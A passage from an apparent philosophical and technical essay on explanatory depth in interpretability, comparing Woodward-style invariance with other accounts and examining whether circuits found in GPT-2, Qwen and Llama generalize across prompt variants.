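A more careful measure of range might seem to help. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that it won't, by taking three readings of the claim that deeper generalizations hold under a "greater range" of interventions:

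1. **Number.** Every explanatory generalization survives infinitely many almost identical interventions, so counting would make them all equally deep.
2. **Importance.** One generalization can answer questions at least as important as another's and still explain less well.
3. **Variety.** The same example shows that it can also answer a wider variety of questions and still explain less well.

The example for the last two points is a sample of water that is frozen rather than liquid. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) describes a similar case. One explanation cites the exact temperature, −17.3°C, and a generalization that gives the state of the water at each temperature. The other cites only the fact that the temperature was below zero. The second seems better because its cause is proportional to the effect, meaning roughly that the cause is no more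 specific than the effect requires.

The argument about number rules out ranking generalizations by counting the cases in their ranges. Even when both ranges are infinite, we can still rank two generalizations if one range contains the other, as the piecewise rule's range contains the linear rule's. Many pairs remain unranked because neither range contains the other.

Measuring the length of a range doesn't fill that gap, because the length depends on how X is recorded. With the gate at 1 and X limited to values from 0 to 20, the linear rule is right from 0 to 10 and the rule Y = 5X − 30 is right from 10 to 20, so the two ranges are equally long. If a researcher had recorded the square of X instead, the same ranges would run from 0 to 100 and from 100 to 400, and the second would be three times as long, even though the network hadn't changed. But a range that contains another still contains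 it after any such rescaling.

The water example is a weaker objection than it appears. Anyone who knows that −5 is less than 0 can use the coarse generalization to get every answer that the fine one gives. The two then have the same range, so the preference for the coarse one must have some basis other than range. Woodward could accept that preference, because he defends proportionality as a norm for causal explanation. Proportionality also counts against the weights as an explanation, because 3,000 exact numbers are far more specific than they need to be to explain why Y is 8.

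### Relevance and abstraction

Imbert (2013) argues in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* that range is the wrong thing to measure. His example is Kepler's law of areas, by which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses a general theorem about angular momentum. A planet's angular momentum is proportional to the rate at which the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out area, and it changes only if a force acts at an angle to that line. Gravity acts along the line, so the rate stays constant. The theorem follows from Newton's second law, which gives the exact relation between force and acceleration. The theorem also shows how the rate would change under other forces.

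The other explanation is Newton's geometrical one. Let S be the sun, and suppose the planet moves from A to B in one unit of time. Without any force, it would go the same distance again in the same direction, to a point c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal. If a push at B towards the sun sends the planet to C instead of c, the line from c to C is parallel to SB. The triangles SBc and SBC share the base SB and have the same height, so their areas are also equal, whatever the size of the push.

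Imbert's argument then runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a fact should include only what is relevant to that fact.
2. The exact relation between force and acceleration is irrelevant to the law of areas, which would hold under any relation that kept the change in momentum along the line of the force.
3. The first explanation includes this relation and the second leaves it out, so the second is better.
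4. Woodward's criterion can't deliver that verdict, because neither explanation's range contains the other's. The first covers sideways forces and extra bodies, while the second covers worlds where Newton's exact law is false.
5. The extra questions that the first explanation answers depend on the irrelevant information, so they are no sign of depth.

The best reply is probably that relevance depends on which outcome is being explained. Woodward calls a variable irrelevant if no intervention on it would change the outcome. By that definition, the strength of the push is irrelevant if the outcome is only whether the areas are equal. The first explanation would then be an answer to a different question, about how fast the rate changes. Imbert anticipates a reply like this and insists that the variation of the swept area is a genuine physical quantity, of which the law of areas is one case.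 He concludes that two values of the same quantity can need different explanations, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward look for one function that covers all the values.

In the toy network, the 500 units with a threshold of 10 output nothing when X = 4, so their output weights and the second term of the piecewise rule are irrelevant to why Y is 8. Imbert would presumably prefer the linear rule for this outcome, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward prefer the piecewise rule because it also gives the right answer at X = 12.

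Imbert proposes to measure depth by "would-still" questions, which ask whether the outcome would still have occurred if circumstances had been different. The fewer assumptions an explanation makes, the more circumstances it covers. To explain why Y did not exceed 20, for example, it is enough to say that X was at most 10, that the gate was between 0 and 1, and that the network's output at full gate is never more than 2X in that region. This explanation would still hold if the second group of units had quite different output weights. It is useful to someone who only needs Y not to exceed 20, but it doesn't show how to make Y equal 15.

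This measure ranks the weights lower, but it has trouble with the lookup table. The formula implies the single row "when X is 4 and Z is 1, Y is 8", so the row assumes less, covers more possible circumstances, and should count as deeper. Imbert recognizes a similar problem, and says that his criterion can't stand alone because it would make each fact its own best explanation. It needs a separate account of what may count as a premise, which he doesn't offer.

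Michael Strevens supplies such a restriction in his theory of causal explanation. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, describes the theory as balancing a commitment to representing causal influence against a commitment to leaving out overly specific details. Strevens starts with a causal model that implies the outcome and makes it as abstract as possible without losing that implication. For Y = 8, this would replace the first 500 output weights with the fact that they sum to 2, and the other group with the fact that those units were silent. The lookup table can't serve as a starting model because it represents no causal process.

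Weslake also appeals to abstraction. He measures depth by how many possible situations the whole explanation applies to, including its description of the particular circumstances as well as its laws. An explanation that combines the laws of physics with a description of 6 × 10²³ particular molecules applies to almost no other situation, even though the laws apply everywhere. Similarly, the list of weights describes one network exactly, while the formula describes every network that computes this function, however the computation is divided among its units. Weslake's measure is therefore close to scope, which Hitchcock and Woodward deliberately distinguished from invariance.

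### Stability, breadth and guidance

Woodward's later work (2010) separates several virtues, including proportionality, stability and specificity. Stability is the extent to which a causal relation holds as background conditions change, and specificity is roughly how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's tuning dial has a more specific influence on what the listener hears than its on/off switch, which only determines whether there is any sound. In the toy network, X works like the dial, and a gate that could only be 0 or 1 would work like the switch. But specificity is a property of the relation between X and Y, so we can't use it to distinguish between a table, a formula and a list of weights that all describe that relation.

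Blanchard and colleagues argue that stability is two virtues, breadth and guidance. A generalization has more breadth if it holds in more background circumstances, and more guidance if it specifies more of the circumstances it needs in order to hold. Suppose someone with a gene for risk-taking goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", because it also holds where there is nowhere to bungee-jump. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is more guiding than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", because doctors can use it to identify which patients to worry about. It is no broader, since only the low-density kind does the harm.

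The two can conflict. Imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, but has unpredictable effects on patients with another variant, curing some and making others worse. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers more of the patients who recover, but "among patients with the first variant, the treatment causes recovery" is safer to act on. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether someone wants to maximize benefits or minimize harm.

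They classify Hitchcock and Woodward's theory as rewarding guidance but not breadth, which is only partly right. They count adding "in these circumstances" to "the gene causes bungee-jumping" as an improvement, but Hitchcock and Woodward give no credit for such a proviso, however much it helps someone decide whether to rely on the generalization.

Breadth also has the drawback of favouring causes close to the outcome, such as a transformer's last layers. In a causal chain, the later link is usually broader than the chain as a whole. For example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism by causing thrombosis, but smoking can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" holds in more circumstances than "pregnancy causes embolisms".

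Blanchard and colleagues note that a generalization without exceptions is as broad and as guiding as possible. The network's own arithmetic has no exceptions, so neither breadth nor guidance is a reason to rank explanations in terms of the weights lower.

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski divide explanatory power into five dimensions: insensitivity to background conditions, precision about the outcome, factual accuracy, integration with other knowledge, and cognitive salience, which is how easily people can follow and use the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues read the first as breadth, because it concerns whether the same answer would remain correct if the background changed. As an explanation, the weights do well on precision and accuracy and very badly on salience. Keeping the dimensions separate shows exactly what is wrong with the weights but doesn't produce an overall ranking.

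### Fine-tuning

*Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* does offer a single number. For each parameter i in an explanation, let Δᵢ be the length of the range of values it could take, and vᵢ the length of the range around its actual value within which the outcome doesn't change significantly. Then

Gᵢ = log₁₀(Δᵢ / vᵢ)

D = 1 / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂)…(1 + Gₙ)]

Gᵢ measures how finely tuned the outcome is to that parameter, and D is the depth, which is at most 1. The main example is the flatness of space. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, the density of the early universe had to match a critical value to within about one part in 10⁵² for space to look as flat as it does now. If the initial density could have been anything up to ten times the critical value, the formula gives a depth of about 0.02. If the universe first went through enough rapid inflation, almost any initial density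 would lead to space this flat, and the depth is close to 1.

For the toy network, suppose X can range from 0 to 20 and the gate Z from 0 to 2, and count a change as significant if Y leaves the range from 6 to 10. With Z at 1, X can vary from 3 to 5 without a significant change, so the fine-tuning of X is log₁₀(20/2), or 1. With X at 4, Z can vary from 0.75 to 1.25, so the fine-tuning of Z is log₁₀(2/0.5), or about 0.6.

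| Account of Y = 8 | Depth |
|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.50 |
| Piecewise rule | 0.50 |
| Full rule | 0.31 |
| 3,000 weights, each of which could vary only slightly | 0.31 |
| 3,000 weights, with output weights that could be anywhere from −1 to 1 | less than 10⁻⁵⁷ |

On this measure, the full rule is shallower than the linear rule because it mentions another factor that could have changed the outcome. Hitchcock and Woodward's account gives the opposite order. This seems a strange reason to prefer the linear rule, since Y depends on the gate whether or not the explanation mentions it. The measure may work better for comparing different physical theories than for comparing more and less complete descriptions of one system.

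The depth it assigns to the list of weights depends almost entirely on how far each weight is assumed to vary. If each weight could vary only slightly, no single one would matter and the list would be as deep as the formula. If the output weights could be anywhere from −1 to 1, each of the first 500 would lower the depth by nearly a quarter. The paper acknowledges that someone has to choose the parameters and their ranges. Rescaling is a problem here too, because replacing a parameter with its logarithm changes Δᵢ/vᵢ.

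This paper, like Imbert and like Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, links depth to an outcome that stays the same. Hitchcock and Woodward instead link it to a formula that stays true while the outcome changes. *Explanatory abstractions* (Jansson and Saatsi, 2019) discusses a related claim that some abstract explanations work by showing what an outcome doesn't depend on, whereas causal explanations show what it does depend on.

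### Unification and explanatory virtues

Philip Kitcher measures explanatory success across a whole body of knowledge. In his view, scientists explain by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, and a pattern is better if it strictly limits what fits it. Newton's laws do well because the same kind of derivation covers planets, tides and falling bodies. A lookup table does badly because each row is a separate fact. An explanation that cites the weights is harder to judge. "Multiply the inputs by the weights, apply the thresholds and add up the results" is a strict pattern that yields every output of many networks. To rate this explanation lower, someone using Kitcher's measure would also have to count the 3,000 numbers that go into the pattern.

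Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn unification and other virtues into formulas for interpretability research. Part of their motivation is a pair of published explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both appeared valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms. If E is an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ are the observations, its co-explanation score is

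log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

The score is high when an explanation makes the observations more likely together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose Y is 8 at X = 4 and 14 at X = 7. In one explanation, the gate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5 but stays the same for both runs. Each observation then has probability 0.5, and so does the pair, so the score is log(0.5/0.25), or log 2. In another, the gate is set at random for each run. The pair then has probability 0.25, so the score is log 1, which is 0. Unification is the average of this score over the observations that might have occurred.

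This captures something real about the first explanation, but it fails when an explanation makes the observations certain. If the gate's setting is known, the full rule gives the observations a probability of 1, both individually and together, so it also scores 0. The lookup table and the weights score 0 too. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish the full rule from the table, even though only the full rule connects separate facts.

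Simplicity has to separate them instead, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several kinds. Conciseness is the length of the description. At 32 bits per number, the weights take 96,000 bits and the table's outputs about 2,000, while the formula takes fewer than 200 as plain text. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate the explanation. By this measure the weights are much simpler, because a short program can print 500 identical units and then another 500. A trained network's weights are rarely so regular, but the example shows that two reasonable measures of simplicity can disagree about the same weights.

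They also borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. By their definition, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase its accuracy minus its complexity. The list of weights probably fails this test, because deleting one unit from the first group shortens the list and changes the answer at X = 4 by only 0.2%, which most researchers would tolerate.

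Not all of these virtues fit Hitchcock and Woodward's theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit explanations for appealing to general laws, for instance, but Hitchcock and Woodward think explanations don't need to. The purposes also differ, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi value properties that indicate that an explanation is true. Researchers need such properties when two explanations contradict each other. But the table, the formula and the weights are all true of the toy network, so evidence of truth can't make one deeper than another.

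They apply the framework to four families of methods, including circuit analysis, and conclude that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles. They regard compact proofs as promising. In this approach, a researcher uses an account of the mechanism to prove a guarantee about the network's performance. Checking every input would also prove the guarantee, so the researcher credits the account only if it shortens the proof. This approach favors explanations that are both short and correct about the network, which few of the philosophers' measures do.

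Their companion paper adds a test, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's own activations. The lookup table fails because it has no intermediate steps. The weights pass perfectly, but the formula passes only if researchers may treat the summed output of 500 units as one step.

### Who the explanation is for

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, point out that Woodward and Hitchcock's theory doesn't settle which what-if questions matter most or what counts as a suitable resource for answering them. They look for the answers in what the listener already knows. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned. He knows that either a sunny trip to Rome or a tanning salon would account for it, which leaves five possible combinations of Rome, sunshine and salon. When Alice replies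 that she was in Rome, only two remain, and it was sunny in both. If Bob already knew that it had rained there all week, the same reply would explain much less.

Potochnik makes a related criticism of Strevens. Strevens calls the background that an explanation takes for granted its framework, and he doesn't think that having one makes an explanation better. Potochnik thinks it does, because explanations have a role in communication, and she argues that this undermines his notion of depth.

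The formula is a better explanation than the weights only for listeners who can't easily work out what the weights imply. The simplest listener in Harding and colleagues' model just rules out every situation that is inconsistent with what the speaker said. Such a listener would learn at least as much from the 3,000 weights as from the formula, which follows from them. On this view the same account could be deep for a verifier, which uses all the weights to prove a bound, and shallow for the engineer who has to decide what to do with the result.

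## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt hold for others?

The three-step rule for the indirect object task gives no answer when a prompt repeats both names. Nainani and colleagues wrote such prompts to see whether the circuit in GPT-2 small would fail on them, as the rule implies. The circuit favoured the right name even more strongly than the full model did. This result was due to how researchers test circuits.

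### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani and colleagues added sentences to the original prompt:

- **DoubleIO:** "Mary was happy." follows the opening clause about the store, and "John gave a drink to" becomes a separate sentence
- **TripleIO:** the same, with "Mary sat on a bench." before the last sentence

The right answer is still "Mary", the indirect object (IO), which now appears two or three times. Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts in each format. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's, without correcting for the score of a fully ablated model.

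| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Original circuit, logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

On DoubleIO prompts, the model still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John", but its preference for "Mary" weakens each time that name is repeated, while the circuit's preference hardly changes. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on similar prompts and found that its performance dropped, but they had not run the circuit on them.

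A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model perfectly, so 2.586 is a much worse result than 0.895. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's accuracy on the new prompts, which was nearly perfect, would have missed this and concluded that the circuit generalizes very well.

### How the ablation supplies the answer

Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject, "John". It works as follows:

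1. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies the token position at which each path starts. In the original prompts "John" was the only repeated name, so the only path to the last word through the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads starts at the second "John".
2. To test the circuit, a researcher replaces the activations on all other paths with averages. In a DoubleIO prompt this also removes the path that starts at the second "Mary".
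3. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0), a Duplicate Token Head, responds about equally to the two repeated names in the full model. In the circuit it responds mainly to "John".
4. The same imbalance then appears in two Induction Heads, 5.5 and 5.9.
5. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much.
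6. The Name Movers therefore turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

Some heads behave similarly in the circuit and the full model. S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" in both, which may be why the full model usually gets the answer right.

To run this test, the researcher has to specify which token counts as S2. In the original prompts, it is the repeated name. DoubleIO prompts repeat both names, and S2 is by definition the one that is the wrong answer. Part of the circuit's success therefore comes from the researcher's labels. If the researcher had kept the path from the second "Mary" and removed the one from the second "John", the circuit would presumably have favoured "John".

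Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts. They found all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit, and no new heads. The DoubleIO circuit has ten more edges, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. The TripleIO circuit has those ten plus another ten for the third "Mary". The original circuit therefore makes up 92% of the edges in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% in the TripleIO circuit.

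The new DoubleIO circuit has a logit difference of 1.621 and a faithfulness score of about 0.77. For the new TripleIO circuit, the values are 0.974 and about 0.79. The TripleIO circuit is now much closer to the model, with the gap in logit difference shrinking from 1.95 to 0.25. The added edges account for the direction of the original error, but they bring the DoubleIO circuit only slightly closer to the model, from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low.

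### What the scores refute

The original circuit came with the claim that the model's output hardly depends on the edges left out. This is false for the new prompts, but it could still be true for the original ones, which had no second "Mary" for information to flow from.

The three-step rule is also false as a general description of the model's behavior, because the model usually gives an answer where the rule gives none. However, Wang and colleagues also describe the algorithm as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. On their prompts, the two descriptions always agree. On DoubleIO prompts, the three-step rule gives no answer, while the second description correctly gives "Mary".

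That other statement doesn't explain why the model's preference for "Mary" weakens when "Mary" is repeated. It is also framed in terms of grammar, while the heads in the circuit detect repetition. In all three prompt formats, the subject of the last clause is also the name mentioned most recently, so the rule "output the name that was not mentioned last" would fit the answers equally well. Prompts on which the two rules give different answers would be a useful further test.

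The faithfulness score was far from 1, which correctly indicated a mismatch between the circuit and the model. The experiment shows that a circuit's good performance is not enough to conclude that the model works the same way. The problem is likely to recur wherever a circuit specifies token positions and someone applies it to prompts with additional positions.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". This fairly describes the heads, most of which keep their roles. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, though, the original account left the number of times the indirect object occurs in the background, and the enlarged circuit turns it into a variable. The extra edges carry no signal on the original prompts, so the enlarged account covers both the old and new cases and is deeper. It remains incomplete because it doesn't explain how the model chooses between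 two repeated names. One clue from Nainani and colleagues is that head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object.

### Testing 136 pairs of variants

One task in one small model is a narrow basis for conclusions about circuits. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists where some objects are, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then asks about one of them by ending with "Box D contains the".

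They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some changed the number of names or objects, some the wording or word order, and some the vocabulary, for example "Person X" in place of a name. For each variant they found a circuit with EAP-IG from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on 200 new prompts from each variant it was to be compared with. The shortfall of variant i's circuit on variant j is

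Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where C_i and C_j are the two circuits, D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j, and f is faithfulness with the correction for a fully ablated model. The circuit fails to transfer if this shortfall is larger than sampling noise would explain, typically about 0.06. Rai and colleagues compared only variants that differ in one respect and only models that could do the task, which left 136 pairs.

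| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. One of the largest failures occurs when Qwen has to recall one of eight objects. On prompts about the eighth object, the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.93, but the circuit found on prompts about the first object scores 0.27. Rai and colleagues describe this as a single circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their table the first-object circuit scores 0.80 on its own prompts, so its fall is from 0.80. The circuits also share fewer edges when the objects' positions are further apart. The Jaccard index is 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

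These counts depend on a one-sided test. The eighth-object circuit scores 1.22 on first-object prompts, and Rai and colleagues count this as a successful transfer because it is no lower than the first-object circuit's 0.80. By the same standard, the original indirect object circuit would pass on TripleIO, where it scores 2.586. Probably fewer than 43 pairs would transfer both ways under a test that also penalized overshooting.

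Other failures are very small. Two pairs in the addition task count as one-way, although no circuit in that task falls short by more than about 0.03. The seven pairs that fail both ways also include a narrow failure. Qwen's eighth-object circuit falls short by 0.059 on fourth-object prompts, just above that pair's noise threshold of 0.053.

The change from names to letters is the clearest of the seven. In all three models, the circuit found on either variant fails to transfer to the other. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of only 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same variant.

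One of the indirect object variants has the same form as DoubleIO. GPT-2's circuit for ordinary two-name prompts scores 0.61 on it, slightly above the 0.56 scored by the variant's own circuit, and shows no sign of the overshoot that Nainani and colleagues found. This is probably because Rai and colleagues' circuits don't distinguish token positions. An edge between two heads is kept or removed at all positions together, so the path from "John" can't be kept while the same path from "Mary" is removed.

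### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also asked what happens if a researcher unknowingly studies prompts that the model handles in different ways. They made datasets that were half one task and half another, and found a single circuit for each mixture. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
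|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. The mixed circuit is mostly a union of the other two. Of its edges, 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for a single mechanism that does both tasks.

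The same pattern appeared in all ten combinations of tasks and models tested with EAP-IG. With the cruder EAP method, it appeared in seven of nine. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had in effect captured only addition. Mixing therefore doesn't always produce a combined circuit, but when it does, you can't tell from the faithfulness score.

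A model may use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task, as it might for prompts about addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues call this mechanistic diversity within a task. Standard methods return one circuit for all the prompts, so they would hide such diversity if it existed.

### Grouping the prompts first

Their remedy is to sort the prompts into groups and then find a circuit for each group. They leave open how to do the sorting, and try one automatic method:

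1. Compute an importance score for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these sets, which can involve about a million possible edges, into 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts whose numbers are similar.
5. Run an ordinary circuit discovery method on each group.

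The algorithm isn't told which task or variant a prompt came from. When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters were faithful on sequence completion and scored near zero on almost all indirect object prompts, and the reverse was true of circuits from the indirect object clusters. Random groups of the same sizes didn't show this pattern, so the clusters reflected a real difference.

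Within a task, the evidence is weaker. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits fail to transfer in either direction, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, the cluster circuits also divided clearly, with different circuits faithful on different variants. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

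Rai and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the right number of clusters in these within-task experiments, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. When they used a statistical rule to choose the number, they typically got ten clusters for prompts of two or three kinds.

A cluster shows that similar edges are important on certain prompts, but not what those edges compute. Prompts could also fall into different clusters because of differences in wording that have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

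### The same heads with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, go further and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the heads that directly affect the answer, then identify which earlier components made each head attend where it did, and through which directions in the residual stream. They call the content of such a direction a signal. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but differ in the signals those heads receive.

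In GPT-2 small, the indirect object circuits fall into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. Surface wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits form more clusters, and these follow the wording. An account of this task may therefore have to include different factors for different models.

Franco and colleagues traced part of the difference in GPT-2 to Name Mover Head 9.9. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that an automated labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and this mark leads head 9.9 to attend to the name. When the right name comes first, that mark can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. Head 9.9 copies a name in both cases, so a comparison of components would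 have shown no difference in its role.

The labels are tentative, since a language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a test of whether their label was meaningful. Other work also supports the division by name order. Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit for prompts with the correct name first scores 0.52 on prompts with the correct name second, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.85. The circuit for prompts with the correct name second scores 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on them. But 0.59 is low for a circuit tested on its own kind of prompt, so some of this asymmetry may reflect a poor circuit rather than a separate mechanism.

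Shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism for another reason. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found a circuit for each example and defined the task's circuit as the heads and MLPs that appear in at least half of the example circuits. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit, which looks like strong evidence that the model does each task consistently.

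Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of other tasks, which lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit (the average difference was 0.7 percentage points). The circuits of different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. When they built circuits from individual neurons within MLPs, the circuits became specific to their tasks, but the task circuit then covered only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit.

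This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits transfer badly between tasks, because the experiments measure different things. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, while Rai and colleagues kept the circuit and ablated the rest. If every task needs certain MLPs, removing them will damage every task, but keeping them won't be enough for any one task without the parts specific to it. Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads reappear on the new prompts would therefore be more informative if they had shown that those heads don't also reappear for unrelated tasks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models (2024)* notes that the indirect object circuit shares induction heads with circuits for other tasks.

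### Circuits that do transfer

In Rai and colleagues' data, circuits transfer best on sequence completion. All nine pairs transfer both ways, and in Qwen the three circuits score within 0.02 of one another on every variant. Completing a repeated sequence always requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what followed, so it isn't surprising that one mechanism covers all the variants. Addition circuits also transfer well. A circuit found on "10 + 50 =" scores 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", where the circuit found on those questions scores 0.97. However, the operands and answers were all single tokens, so this is little evidence about longer sums.

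In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and answers in words taken from it. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, tested whether circuits for this task transfer to more realistic text. They built 1,000 questions with passages in which they had replaced the true answer with a plausible false one. For example, a passage might say that the Space Needle was in New York. A model that answered "New York" had to be using the passage and not its memory. They used these questions to extract circuits from Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.

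Removing the circuit's direct connections to the output also lowered accuracy on three established question sets, more than removing a random circuit did. Basu and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes. The result shows that the components matter for the new questions, but a random circuit is too weak a comparison, because given Li and Subramani's results, removing the circuit for an unrelated task might have lowered accuracy as much. The experiment also does not show that the circuit alone would be enough to answer the new questions.

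On the constructed questions, Basu and colleagues found one attention head in each model that attends sharply to the answer in the passage. They then used that head on the established collections to identify the sentence an answer came from, and it was more accurate than several other methods, including asking the model. This is better evidence because the head kept a specific role on new text, which is harder to explain by general importance. In Vicuna, the method got worse on long passages, but that model accepts only 2,048 tokens.

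### A shallow explanation or several mechanisms?

When a circuit fails on a new kind of prompt, the original explanation may have left out a variable, or the model may be using a different mechanism. These cases differ partly in whether one explanation can cover both kinds of prompt without just joining two separate explanations.

Llama's two-name circuit seems to leave out edges that matter. It scores 0.57 on three-name prompts, where the three-name circuit scores 0.98. The three-name circuit also scores 0.98 on two-name prompts, above the two-name circuit's 0.90. Both circuits have the same number of edges, so size doesn't explain the difference. The simplest reading is that two-name prompts never required the model to use some of the edges that matter, and that an explanation based on those prompts was shallow. DoubleIO is similar, since a few additional inputs to the same heads account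 for much of the change.

If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, that suggests separate mechanisms, but both circuits could be incomplete pieces of a larger one. A combined circuit that is faithful to both kinds of prompts wouldn't settle the question either, because the circuit for addition and entity binding was faithful to both. Stronger evidence would be that disabling the parts found only in each circuit harms performance on its own kind of prompt and spares the other. Faithfulness scores alone don't show this for names and letters.

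Basu and colleagues compared how models answer questions from a passage and from memory. To make the models rely on memory, they replaced the answer in a second set of passages with a meaningless token. The circuit for answering from memory needed more than 30 attention heads, compared with about 10 for answering from the passage, and the two shared few components. When Basu and colleagues increased attention to the meaningless token in the layers of the passage circuit, the models gave that token as their answer to 92% of the questions they had previously answered from memory. Question answering therefore involves at least two mechanisms, and an experimenter can switch a model from one to the other.

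Even then, an explanation can be shallow if it lists the mechanisms without saying when each one operates. In the toy network from earlier, a researcher who studied only values of X below 10 would find a circuit that fails above 10, where the second group of units starts to contribute. The researcher could describe that contribution as a second mechanism or as an extra term in the formula. Under either description, the explanation's depth depends on whether it includes the threshold, because without it nobody can predict what the network will do at X = 12. For question answering, Basu and colleagues can state at least part of the condition, which is whether the passage contains a plausible answer. Rai and colleagues give no such condition for their clusters, and they list assigning new prompts to clusters as an open problem.

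## Would the same circuit be found again with different data or settings?

The circuit a method finds can change even when the kind of prompt stays the same. Suppose two researchers each generate 1,000 sentences from the template about Mary and John and run the same discovery method on GPT-2 small. Their circuits should match, since they are studying the same task in the same model. If the circuits differ, each one partly reflects the particular names and places in its sentences.

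For this reason Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. On one pair of prompts, clean and corrupted, patching gives edge e a score S(e, x, x′). Discovery methods assume that the edge also has a true importance for the task,

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

which is its average score over every pair of prompts the task allows. A researcher has only a sample of pairs, so the sample average is an estimate of μ_e. The circuit is whatever remains after the researcher applies a cut-off to thousands of these estimates at once.

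### Drawing the data again

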